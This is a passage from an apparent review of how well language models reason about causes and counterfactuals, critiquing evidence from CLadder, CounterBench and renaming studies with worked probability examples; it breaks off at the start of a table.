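The forest's score shows that surface features can predict many of CounterBench's answers. The word "or" is plausibly one such feature, because an outcome with an alternative cause is more likely to still happen when one cause is removed. Scores of 66% to 76% are therefore weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning, while scores near 90% are better evidence, particularly from models not trained on the test.

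GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably scored near chance because of the prompt or how they interpreted the questions, rather than because they cannot reason about counterfactuals. This is a judgement from the surrounding evidence, and the cause is still unexplained. Rerunning both models with a prompt that defines "causes" and lets them explain their answers, and counting the "yes" and "no" replies, would largely settle the question.

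### Counterfactuals with numerical answers

Dai and colleagues avoid both the ambiguity and the fixed guess by giving explicit probabilities and asking for a number. Two of their question types come from Pearl. The probability of necessity is the chance that Y would not have occurred without X, given that both occurred. For example, if an alarm sounded and people left a building, it is the chance that they would have stayed without the alarm. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that X would have brought about Y, given that neither occurred.

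Answering such questions requires more than a graph and the size of an effect. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, so a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway, and the probability of necessity is 0. Alternatively, the drug may cure exactly those who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone else, in which case the probability of necessity is 1. No experiment that compares recovery rates can distinguish the two cases, because the rates are 50% in both.

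Dai and colleagues resolve this with an explicit assumption about the background circumstances: each patient has one hidden outcome with the drug and another without it, and the two are independent. A treated patient's recovery then gives no information about the outcome without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 0.5. To compute the correct answers for larger graphs, their program builds a twin network, which has one copy of the graph for the actual world and one for the imagined world, with shared background variables.

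| Model | Average effect | Counterfactual probability | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9% | 20.6% | 18.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 44.8% | 30.7% | 27.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 40.0% |

The first column covers questions about interventions, and the other three cover counterfactuals. Guessing would rarely produce the right number, so these scores are much better than a score of 50% on a yes-or-no test. All four models did worse on the counterfactuals than on the interventions.

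Much of that difference may come from easy questions. In the test set, 39.2% of the average-effect questions were causally naive, but none of the necessity and sufficiency questions were. On the average-effect questions that were not naive, Qwen3-8B scored 17.8%, slightly below its scores on necessity and sufficiency. For this model, at least, counterfactual questions were not consistently harder than intervention questions that required the rules.

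Abduction still seems to cause trouble. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 44.0% of counterfactual probability questions when the known facts lay upstream of the change, so it could skip the full abduction step, but only 12.1% of the others. Those other questions also need longer arithmetic, and Dai and colleagues switched off extra reasoning for every model, so the drop may not come from the logic alone.

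### Composition and decomposition

A model can answer individual counterfactual questions correctly without representing the whole causal graph consistently. Tests of compositional causal reasoning check for consistency by asking about the parts of a causal path as well as the whole path. Suppose that in the chain X → M → Y, background circumstances are independent and no cause ever prevents its effect. If X makes the difference to whether M occurs in 80% of cases, and M makes the difference to whether Y occurs in 50%, then X must make the difference to whether Y occurs in 0.8 · 0.5 = 40%. If a model answered 80%, 50% and 60%, we could tell that its answers were inconsistent without knowing the true figures.

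Maasch and colleagues tested this ability in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). In their summary of the results, Clarke and colleagues say that OpenAI's o1 was the only model that did not get worse as the problems became more complex, and they count this as further evidence that apparent causal competence is fragile. But o1 was an early reasoning model, so the result fits equally well with the view that writing out long reasoning lets a model combine many causal steps.

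*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) found a similar ordering with a different method. It turned school mathematics problems into counterfactual questions with two possible answers, then checked whether the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency implied by a model's answers matched the true values. On average over 50 problems, o1 came closest, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models with 8 billion parameters were among the worst. GPT-4o and a larger Llama model were in between. The sample is small and the problems also require arithmetic, but o1 has now done better on two tests of this kind, so its advantage is less likely to be due to chance.

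*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) instead divides counterfactual reasoning into four tasks:

1. Identify the causal variables.
2. Draw the causal graph.
3. Find the variable that the counterfactual changes.
4. Work out the new values of the intermediate variables and the outcome.

It applies this scheme to eleven existing datasets, which cover ordinary language, mathematics, programming and images, and supplies reference graphs for checking the separate tasks. CounterBench's questions name every variable, list every arrow and state what changes, so almost all of their difficulty lies in the fourth task. A model that does well on CounterBench may still fail on a counterfactual about a news report or a computer program, where it has to find the variables and the graph itself.

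## What do high scores on the CLadder benchmark show?

CLadder is named after Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and it tests all three levels, whereas CounterBench tests only counterfactuals. It is one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning in language models. When Clarke and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 nearly 10,000 CLadder questions in 2026, it answered 81.4% correctly with reasoning switched off and 94.7% with it on. Many researchers have taken high CLadder scores as evidence that models can reason about causes, but Clarke and colleagues argue that the models have more likely learned superficial patterns from CLadder data in their training text. They have strong evidence that such patterns exist, but much weaker evidence that the leading models depend on them.

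### How a program writes the questions

Jin, Chen and colleagues, in *CLADDER*, published the test in 2023. (Zhijing Jin also led the work on Corr2Cause.) Their program writes a question in five steps:

1. It picks a small causal graph, usually with three or four variables, from a list of textbook cases such as a chain or a confounder.
2. It picks one of ten types of question.
3. It derives the formula that answers this question for this graph, using do-calculus or the rules for counterfactuals.
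4. It generates the probabilities that the formula needs and calculates the answer.
5. It picks a story, which supplies a name for each variable, and puts everything into English with sentence templates.

The finished text opens with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned causes. It then lists the direct effects, states the probabilities and ends with a yes-or-no question. The main version has 10,112 questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The table illustrates the ten types with invented medical examples.

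| Type | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | association | Is recovery more likely than not? |
| Correlation | association | Is recovery more common among people who took the drug? |
| Explaining away | association | Among hospital patients, is flu less common in those with a broken leg? |
| Average effect | intervention | Will taking the drug make recovery more likely? |
| Back-door adjustment | intervention | Should we compare all patients, or only patients of the same age? |
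| Collider bias | intervention | Flu and broken legs correlate among hospital patients. Does one affect the other? |
| Deterministic counterfactual | counterfactual | Would this patient have recovered without the drug? |
| Effect on the treated | counterfactual | Would those who took the drug have recovered less often without it? |
| Direct effect | counterfactual | Does the drug help other than by lowering blood pressure? |
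| Indirect effect | counterfactual | Does the drug help by lowering blood pressure? |

CLadder's answers seem reliable, at least as arithmetic. *RE-IMAGINE* describes a program that recalculated the answers to 8,365 of the questions and got different results for only 60. The program used CLadder's own formulas, however, so it could not have detected a wrong formula. People find the questions hard. One expert answered 82% of a random sample of 50 correctly, though a figure from so few questions could easily be ten points off.

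### A confounded example

Suppose a drug (X) affects recovery (Y), and the severity of the illness (Z) affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Half of the patients are severely ill. Of these, 80% take the drug, compared with 20% of the mildly ill. The recovery rates are as follows.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40% | 30% |
| Mildly ill | 90% | 80% |

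Does the drug make recovery more likely? Someone who only observed the patients would compare those who took it with those who didn't. Because severely ill patients take the drug more often, they make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.5

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.7

The difference is −0.2, so the drug looks harmful. To find its effect, we have to give both groups the same mix of patients. This is adjustment for Z, with the formula derived earlier from the rules of do-calculus:

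P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.55

The causal effect is +0.1, so the correct answer is "yes".

If severity did not influence who took the drug, there would be no back-door path, and comparing the two observed recovery rates would give the effect. Many CLadder questions are of this simpler kind. They state two probabilities, and a model can answer correctly by checking which is larger, without using the graph.

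A model can answer even the confounded example correctly without adjusting for severity. The drug raises recovery by ten points among both the severely ill and the mildly ill, so comparing the two numbers in either row is enough to get "yes". Adjustment only matters to the final answer if the rows disagree, or if the question also states the misleading totals of 50% and 70%. According to Jin and colleagues, the formula determines which probabilities a question has to include, and the adjustment formula doesn't need those totals.

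Jin and colleagues' main example question does include overall fatality rates, but they are impossible. Among vaccinated people, it gives a fatality rate of 4% for the vulnerable, 1% for the strong and 5% overall. An overall rate is an average of the group rates, so it can't be higher than both. The printed answer is still right because the adjustment formula doesn't use the overall rate.

### Scores and prompts since 2023

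The models of 2023 did poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%, which is close to guessing, and GPT-4 scored 62.0%. Jin and colleagues then wrote CausalCoT, the prompt that the makers of CounterBench later borrowed. It tells the model to do the following before it answers:

1. Extract the causal graph.
2. Identify the type of question.
3. Write the question in symbols.
4. Collect the stated probabilities.
5. Derive a formula that these probabilities can fill.
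6. Calculate the result.

The CausalCoT prompt raised GPT-4's score to 70.4%. About three quarters of the gain came from questions about association, where accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% on interventions and from 61% to 62% on counterfactuals. Questions about association need only ordinary probability theory, so the prompt improved GPT-4's handling of probabilities more than its causal reasoning.

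A yes-or-no answer can also be correct despite mistakes in the working. The paper's illustration of CausalCoT attaches all four fatality rates from the vaccination example to the wrong groups. The calculated effect is −0.021 instead of −0.039, but both are negative, so the final answer is still correct.

Newer models no longer benefit from CausalCoT. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) tested thirteen models on 1,000 CLadder questions, each with three sets of variable names. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored highest, at 88.1% and 86.8%. The researchers also compared prompts on GPT-4o. The last column of the table covers only counterfactual questions with familiar names.

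| Method with GPT-4o | All questions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 82.0% | 70.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 83.2% | 71.1% |
| CausalCoT | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| CausalToT | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| CausalPoT | 90.8% | 92.5% |

The plain prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" at the end of the reply, so GPT-4o could already write out its working first. That is probably why giving it a list of steps didn't help. The prompt used by Clarke and colleagues may have left less room for working, which could explain why GPT-4o scored only 70.6% in their tests.

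Shrestha and colleagues invented the last two methods. In CausalToT, the model proposes three versions of each difficult step, scores them itself and continues with the best one. In CausalPoT, it writes a program that uses DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, and then answers from the program's output. The large gain on counterfactuals is useful to anyone who wants correct answers, but it is not good evidence that GPT-4o can derive them, because DoWhy does part of the derivation and the prompt includes a worked program for each of the three levels.

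A second model can also catch errors. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) ran two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions. Alone, Qwen3-32B scored 84.2% and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%. The researchers then had one model criticise the other's answer, with up to four turns if they disagreed. This raised the scores to 89.4% and 87.5%, with the largest gains on counterfactual questions.

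### Patterns that predict the answers

Clarke and colleagues tested whether CLadder can be passed without causal reasoning. They used its program to generate 9,866 new questions, then trained the random forest that they also tried on CounterBench. The forest's inputs included the question's length, whether certain words appeared, the first, second and last probabilities, and how these probabilities compared in size. It scored 86.8% on held-out questions, higher than GPT-5.5's score with reasoning off.

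The forest did best on the question types with the simplest patterns. For questions about average effects, the first two probabilities and the direction of the question ("increase" or "decrease") almost always determine the answer. The answer to a collider-bias question depends only on the wording. It is always "no" if the question is whether X affects Y, and always "yes" if the question is whether X does *not* affect Y. The text also states a correlation between X and Y, but the program never uses it to work out the answer.

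The stories are predictable too. In the "easy" version of CLadder, the program's settings give each causal influence in a story a consistent direction, so knowing the story is often enough to guess the answer. The "hard" version reverses these directions.

Clarke and colleagues also found that language models can quickly learn to answer CLadder questions. They fine-tuned four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters on public CLadder questions, using only the final answers. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The researchers think the models learned surface patterns, because the small models improved about as fast as the large one.

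That reading is reasonable, but the test can't confirm it. The training and test questions came from the same program, so a model that had learned the correct formulas would also have improved. The fine-tuned models later did better than chance on CounterBench, which suggests that some of what they learned was not specific to CLadder.

Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study as finding CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. In that study, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks, mostly from the words and word pairs in each question. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Nine benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2, which on a balanced yes-or-no test means an accuracy above 60%.

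The two findings are compatible because a classifier that counts words can't determine which of two percentages is larger, whereas the random forest received that comparison as an input feature. Comparing two probabilities is often the last step of a correct derivation. The forest's score therefore shows that many CLadder questions need very little causal reasoning, not that their wording gives most of the answers away.

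### Do the leading models use these patterns?

If GPT-5.5 and similar models had learned the same patterns as the forest, they would do well where the forest does well and badly where it fails. The table compares their accuracy on the ten question types, with "Sol" standing for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | Sol, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
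| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Average effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Indirect effect | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
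| Back-door adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The match is poor, because the forest fails on deterministic counterfactuals, where GPT-5.5 with reasoning does well. These questions have no useful percentages to compare, so a model has to work out which events would still happen. There could be a shortcut that the forest's features miss, but Clarke and colleagues have not identified one.

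The collider bias results are even stronger evidence that these models haven't absorbed CLadder's patterns, because these questions have the easiest pattern in the benchmark. A model that had absorbed it should get them right immediately, but GPT-5.5 scored only slightly better than guessing with reasoning off, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 69.7% with reasoning on.

The low scores also suggest weak formal reasoning, since the rule for colliders always gives the right answer. In Vamosi and Forkert's example of the mistake, talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and their correlation among admitted students is −0.66. Asked whether talent affects effort, DeepSeek-R1 first answered yes, citing the substantial correlation. It changed its answer after Qwen3 replied that the correlation came from looking only at admitted students. The first answer confuses correlation with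 causation, and a model that had learned the wording pattern would not have given it.

The forest beats every language model on questions about effects on the treated. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.6%, 88.6% and 88.3% with reasoning on. Scores this close suggest that the three models' answers differ from CLadder's on largely the same questions, perhaps because the models' interpretation of the wording differs from the intended one. A forest trained on CLadder's answers would learn the intended interpretation even if it was unnatural.

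Clarke and colleagues' other results also count against a dependence on stories. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy version of CLadder and 94.5% on the hard one. Since the hard version reverses the causal directions, a model that guessed from the story would have failed on at least one of them. (The same model did equally well on the versions with unusual or invented names.)

The benefit from reasoning is also hard to explain by learned patterns. The fine-tuned open models scored above 94% without writing out any steps, so a model that has learned the patterns can answer immediately. GPT-5.5 needed to reason to reach that level. Patterns may explain part of its 81.4% score with reasoning off, but the further 13 points came from working through the questions.

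### Removing information from the questions

In some experiments, Clarke and colleagues removed information that a formal derivation needs. They deleted the opening statement about a self-contained world, the description of the causal graph, or both. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to be reasoning formally, since the questions have no definite answer without a graph.

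However, a reader can often reconstruct the graph from the remaining text. In the drug example, that text would give the share of severely ill patients and the recovery rates by severity and treatment. If severity were instead a consequence of the drug, the question would have to include the rates of severe illness with and without the drug. The numbers provided therefore indicate which formula to use. The variable names also help, because anyone would guess that severity affects recovery and not the reverse. A model that inferred the graph from these clues and then applied the adjustment formula would score almost as well as before. It would still be using a causal rule, but with a premise that the question no longer stated.

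*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) had raised the related concern that a model told to imagine a self-contained world may still use what it already knows about the direction of causation. The small effect of deleting that instruction fits this concern, but it fits equally well with a model that assumes a self-contained world by default, as students do with textbook problems.

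The researchers next deleted the first probability in each question, then the second, then all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed between roughly 61% and 71%. They had expected chance accuracy (50%) because nobody could calculate the answers any more.

For some questions, that expectation is wrong. Suppose we delete the 80% recovery rate of mildly ill patients without the drug and call the missing value p. The effect of the drug is then

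0.5 · (0.9 − p) + 0.5 · (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.5 − 0.5p

This is positive for every p below 1, so a careful reasoner could still prove that the answer is "yes". If the 90% were missing instead, the answer would be "yes" only if the missing value were above 70%. The reasoner would have good grounds to guess "yes" from the other numbers, but could not be certain.

This can't explain the results when all the probabilities were removed. Part of the explanation is that 15% of the generated questions, those on collider bias, back-door adjustment and deterministic counterfactuals, never needed any. If the averages cover all ten types, a model that answered these perfectly and guessed at random on the rest would score 57%. The remaining 4 to 14 points must come from other sources, such as commonsense causal knowledge or patterns learned from CLadder. For example, if a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to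 a question about smoking and cancer without the numbers, "yes" is the sensible guess.

So the models can use other clues when the necessary information is missing. It doesn't follow that they rely on these clues when the information is there. Showing that would require questions where the clues and the correct derivation lead to different answers.

In a final experiment, the researchers deleted one token at a time from questions about marginal probability and ran GPT-5.2 a hundred times on each version. The model always answered one question correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. It answered a nearly identical question with different names correctly only 8% of the time, but deleting any of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%.

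Answers this unstable can't come from a reliable derivation. But the model was apparently answering with reasoning off, and these questions require adding up several products, which is hard to do in one step. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on this type with reasoning off and 99.1% with it on. With reasoning on, there can be few questions that the model usually gets wrong, so the instability is probably better evidence of how the model answers directly than of what it can work out.

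### Have the models seen CLadder before?

CLadder has been public since 2023, and many copies of its questions are online. Newer models score higher, which could be because more of them trained on these questions, because models have become better at reasoning, or both. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the training data of commercial models. The most direct evidence they cite that models trained on CLadder is a report by Maasch and colleagues that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in the style of CLadder without being asked to.

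Word-for-word memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores. Shrestha and colleagues tested their thirteen models for it and found no sign that they had memorised CLadder questions. GPT-5.5 also did as well on the newly generated questions (94.7%) as on the public ones (94.1% to 95.2%). But Clarke and colleagues are right that generating fresh questions protects a benchmark only against memorised answers. The same program generated both sets of questions, so these checks don't rule out that a model learned patterns in the program's output.

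Exposure to CLadder could also have taught models to reason formally about causes, because its explanations spell out each derivation, including when to adjust for a confounder. A model that learned the adjustment formula from these explanations and can apply it to a new graph is still reasoning formally.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

A better test would change the correct answer while barely changing the question's wording. In the drug example, the question could state all seven probabilities: the share of patients who are severely ill, the share of each severity group who take the drug, and the four recovery rates. Reversing one arrow, so that the drug affects severity instead of severity affecting who takes the drug, would then change the correct answer.

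| Arrow between drug and severity | Correct calculation | Effect of the drug | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity → drug | adjust for severity | +0.1 | yes |
| Drug → severity | compare the observed rates | −0.2 | no |

In the second graph, the drug acts partly by making patients more severely ill, so adjusting for severity would remove part of its effect. Both graphs connect every pair of variables, so they are Markov equivalent and the same seven numbers fit either. The correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other only because the descriptions of the graph differ. A model that ignored the graph would give the same answer to both questions and be right half the time.

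*RE-IMAGINE* used a program to add a sentence to CLadder questions, replacing one of the stated probabilities with a new value. The accuracy of the best GPT, Llama and Phi models tested fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy less.

We would expect this from models that compare the first numbers they find. But the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models also had to account for the correction without writing out any steps. The correction doesn't always matter. In the printed example, a husband and a wife can each set an alarm, and the question is about the husband's direct effect on whether it rings. The table gives the probability that it rings.

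| | Husband sets it | Husband doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wife sets it | 86% | 54% |
| Wife doesn't | 41% | 8% |

When the husband doesn't set the alarm, the wife does so 74% of the time. To isolate his direct effect, we keep her behaviour at that level and change only his:

0.74 · (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 · (0.41 − 0.08) = 0.32

The added sentence raises the 8% to 25%, which lowers the effect to 0.28. The answer is "yes" either way, so a model that overlooked the correction would still answer correctly. Unless we know how many corrections change the answer, it is hard to say how much of the 20-point loss comes from models ignoring the corrections and how much from confusion over a longer question.

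Dai and colleagues filtered out causally naive questions, which serves the same purpose as the reversed arrow. Running GPT-5.5 or a newer model, with reasoning enabled, on only the remaining CLadder questions would be a much stronger test of formal causal reasoning than another score on the full benchmark.

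## How much do meaningful names help?

CLadder has its own check for remembered facts. Jin and colleagues took most of its stories from well-known books and papers on causal inference. They expected some of these to be in language models' training data, so they wrote two further versions of the stories. One uses nonsense names such as "zory" and "qixy". The other, which they call anti-commonsensical, keeps real words but replaces the effect with something unusual, such as ear shape, or the cause with something irrelevant, such as playing card games. A model that relied only on remembered facts about smoking and cancer should do much worse on both than on the original stories.

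### Three sets of names in CLadder

Without meaningful names, GPT-4 did not do much worse in 2023, and neither does GPT-5.5 now. The GPT-5.5 figures in the table come from Clarke and colleagues, who tested the model with reasoning on. Its figure for familiar names comes from new questions they generated with the program's "common" settings.

| Model | Familiar names | Nonsense names | Against common sense |
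|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 with CausalCoT | 69.3% | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.1% | 95.2% |

GPT-3.5 scored 3.4 points lower when the names were nonsense, and three instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 scored between 2.0 and 4.2 points lower. But these models were close to guessing whatever the names were. GPT-4 was the first to do clearly better than chance, and it scored slightly higher with nonsense names than with familiar ones.

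GPT-5.5's name gap of 0.6 points could be chance, even with about 10,000 questions in each set. The 1.1-point difference between its last two scores is too large to be chance, but recall can't explain it, because recall should lower scores most when the names go against common sense. Real words may be slightly easier to keep apart than invented ones, even in absurd combinations. The versions also contain different questions, so the mix of graphs and question types may also affect the scores.

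The anti-commonsense version is an easier test than it sounds. Most people believe smoking has no effect on ear shape, so a model that relied on common sense would tend to answer "no" when asked whether smoking makes some ear shape more likely. Half of CLadder's answers are "no", so the model would still be right about half the time. It would score below chance only if the numbers in the questions contradicted a common belief, for instance if they showed that smoking protects people from cancer.

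### Caliper's renamed questions

A cleaner comparison keeps each question and changes only its names. Yu and Zhou did this in June 2026 with Caliper, which turns a CLadder question into a symbolic one as follows:

1. Take the list of variable names that CLadder stores with the question.
2. Number the names that occur in the text in order of appearance, as X1, X2 and so on.
3. Add the plural and other forms of each name, such as "wives" for "wife".
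4. Replace whole words only, starting with the longest names, so that "tar deposit" goes before any shorter name inside it.

Renaming the variables leaves the causal wording and the probabilities unchanged. Yu and Zhou drew 1,500 questions with familiar names, 500 from each level of Pearl's hierarchy, and gave the original and renamed versions to open-weight models. Five small models had 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine large ones had 70 billion to about a trillion. The main results all use direct answering, in which the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its first word.

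| Questions | Models | Original names | Symbolic names | Name gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | small | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | small | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | small | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |
| Intervention | large | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |

On intervention questions, thirteen of the fourteen models did worse after the renaming, while Hermes-3-405B gained 0.8 points. Greater size did not remove the gap. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, lost 10.2 points, while Qwen2.5-72B lost 5.2.

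Yu and Zhou's argument that the renamed questions aren't simply harder to read doesn't hold for the small models. They reason that harder wording would also have lowered scores on the association questions. But the small models scored 50.8% on those questions with the original names, about what guessing would give, so harder wording could hardly have lowered their scores.

The same problem affects the comparison of question types. The largest gap was for questions about average effects, such as whether smoking will increase the chance of cancer, where the small models' scores fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou point out that these questions look most like the causal claims a model could have memorised. They are also the only type on which the small models started with good scores, so those scores had more room to fall.

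A fairer comparison measures each drop in accuracy against the models' lead over guessing. For questions about average effects, the models lost about half of a 22-point lead. For deterministic counterfactuals, they lost about a quarter of an 11-point lead, as accuracy fell from 60.6% to 57.7%. Names therefore seem to matter more for average effects, though the difference is smaller than the raw drops suggest.

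Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate small model, doesn't fit the pattern. After the renaming, it lost only 3.1 points on average effects but 13.9 on back-door questions, which ask how to compare the groups. Back-door questions account for about 7 points of its 8.6-point name gap on interventions. It got 39.7% of the renamed back-door questions right, well below chance. If it had only lost access to remembered facts, it should have guessed and scored near chance, so it must have misread the renamed questions or leaned towards the wrong answer.

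### Recall or confusion?

Yu and Zhou attribute the gaps to memorised associations. Their main evidence, beyond the gaps themselves, is that the gaps vary by story. Averaged over the small models, the gap on intervention questions was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking. The gaps were negative for stories about water, nature and oranges, with water lowest at −8.8. They say people have strong beliefs about the first group of topics but not the second.

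However, they did not measure the strength of those beliefs separately. Their "high-prior" stories are just the five with the largest gaps, including one about penguins, at 18.5 points. The 500 questions are spread over dozens of stories, so a single question can move a story's figure by several points. The vaccine and smoking stories fit the explanation well, but the ranking as a whole is weak evidence for it.

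One of the printed examples makes a better case for recall. Among patients not assigned a drug, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among those assigned it, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. Does having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? The variables include an unobserved one, and the assignment seems to serve as an instrument. With the extra assumption that instruments need, the usual estimate divides one difference by the other:

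(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

The answer is therefore "no", which is also what common sense suggests. But a model that compared only the first two percentages would answer "yes", because they rise from 71% to 76%. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" with 98.8% confidence when given the original names, but "yes" with 54.7% confidence when given the symbolic ones. The simplest explanation is that the familiar words led it to the right answer without the calculation.

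The renaming was imperfect even here, because it replaced "having" but left "sister", so the new question contains the phrase "X3 a sister". In the other two printed examples, described earlier, the renaming errors are bad enough to change the question.

Damage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Suppose that a model can only guess when a question is damaged. The small models were 11.8 points above guessing on intervention questions, so a loss of 7.6 points would require damage to about 64% of them. Yu and Zhou chose the printed examples for their large drops in confidence, which is where damaged questions are most likely to turn up, so the true share is probably lower. (It would not need to be so high if damaged questions led models to the wrong answer more often than not.)

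The models' confidence doesn't show whether the renaming did more than add random noise either. It fell two to five times as much on intervention questions whose answers became wrong after the renaming as on those whose answers stayed right. Yu and Zhou take this as a sign that the renaming did more than add noise, but noise would have a similar effect. An answer changes from "yes" to "no" only when confidence in "yes" falls below 50%, so the changed answers will tend to be those with the largest drops.

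Symbolic names could also lower accuracy by making the variables harder to track. One could distinguish this effect from recall by sorting the questions by whether the correct answer agrees with common sense. If models rely on recall, replacing meaningful names with symbols should lower accuracy when the answer agrees with common sense and raise it when the answer disagrees. If models lose track of the variables, accuracy should fall in both cases. Yu and Zhou do not report this comparison.

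The near-zero gap on questions that already had nonsense names isn't useful evidence either, because the models could hardly answer those questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question, and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them.

### What happens when models can reason?

Yu and Zhou tried three ways of helping the small models with the intervention questions. A structured prompt, with instructions to list the arrows and write out the intervention, reduced the average gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points. But accuracy fell on both versions, from 62.6% to 57.2% with the original names and from 55.6% to 53.4% with symbolic ones, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

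Showing the models five solved questions reduced the gap to 1.4 points, again mostly by lowering accuracy with the original names. However, Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.2% of the renamed questions correctly after seeing the examples, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples. So losing familiar names doesn't put a fixed limit on this model's accuracy. It may have learned from the examples how to reason, or only which percentages to compare.

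The third method was CausalCoT, the step-by-step prompt from the CLadder study. Between 15% and 70% of replies to it had no usable answer, depending on the model. Yu and Zhou conclude that the prompt doesn't work for models of this size, but they cut replies off after 256 tokens. Many derivations must have ended before reaching an answer, so this was not a fair test of whether reasoning helps.

DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model in the study. Its name gap on CLadder was 3.2 points, while the other large models averaged 6.7 and DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, had a gap of 10.2. If R1 answered the same 500 questions, 3.2 points is a net loss of 16 answers, which could be chance. About a fifth of its replies also had no usable answer. The result suggests that reasoning reduces the gap, but it is too imprecise to show whether reasoning removes the gap entirely. GPT-5.5's nearly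 equal scores on CLadder's three versions are better evidence that reasoning can remove it, because they are based on far more questions and the nonsense names leave the grammar intact.

### Larger drops on everyday questions

Yu and Zhou report their largest gaps on two benchmarks other than CLadder. These are CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions about everyday counterfactuals, and e-CARE, which asks for plausible causes and effects and from which they used 1,000 questions. When placeholders replaced the nouns, the accuracy of the nine large models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

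The nouns carry most of the information needed to answer, so these drops of about 30 and 18 points do not measure formal reasoning. Yu and Zhou's own e-CARE results fit this explanation, since 21% of originally correct answers became wrong when the program had replaced at most two nouns, and 37% became wrong when it had replaced eight or more.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a different setting, in which a privacy tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders in a question about solar eclipses. The right and wrong options then both looked partly plausible, and nobody could have identified the intended answer.

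Yu and Zhou found positive gaps in 39 of 40 pairs of model and test, and they treat this as strong combined evidence that models rely on words. But 26 of the pairs come from CRASS and e-CARE. Only the other 14, from CLadder's intervention questions, provide evidence about formal reasoning. Thirteen of those 14 gaps are positive, and all come from models that answered the same questions directly.

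### When meaningful names get in the way

Meaningful names can also lower a model's score. This happened in Kasetty and colleagues' test of intervention effects, where each question includes the whole causal graph and can be answered without outside knowledge.

The revised version of Kasetty and colleagues' study compares three kinds of variable names: random letters; real words from the Tübingen pairs, chosen so that the graph contains a well-known cause and effect, such as altitude and temperature; and real words with no known causal link, as in "age causes temperature". The table gives simple averages over the eight combinations of graph and intervened variable.

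| Model | Random letters | Words with a known link | Words with no known link |
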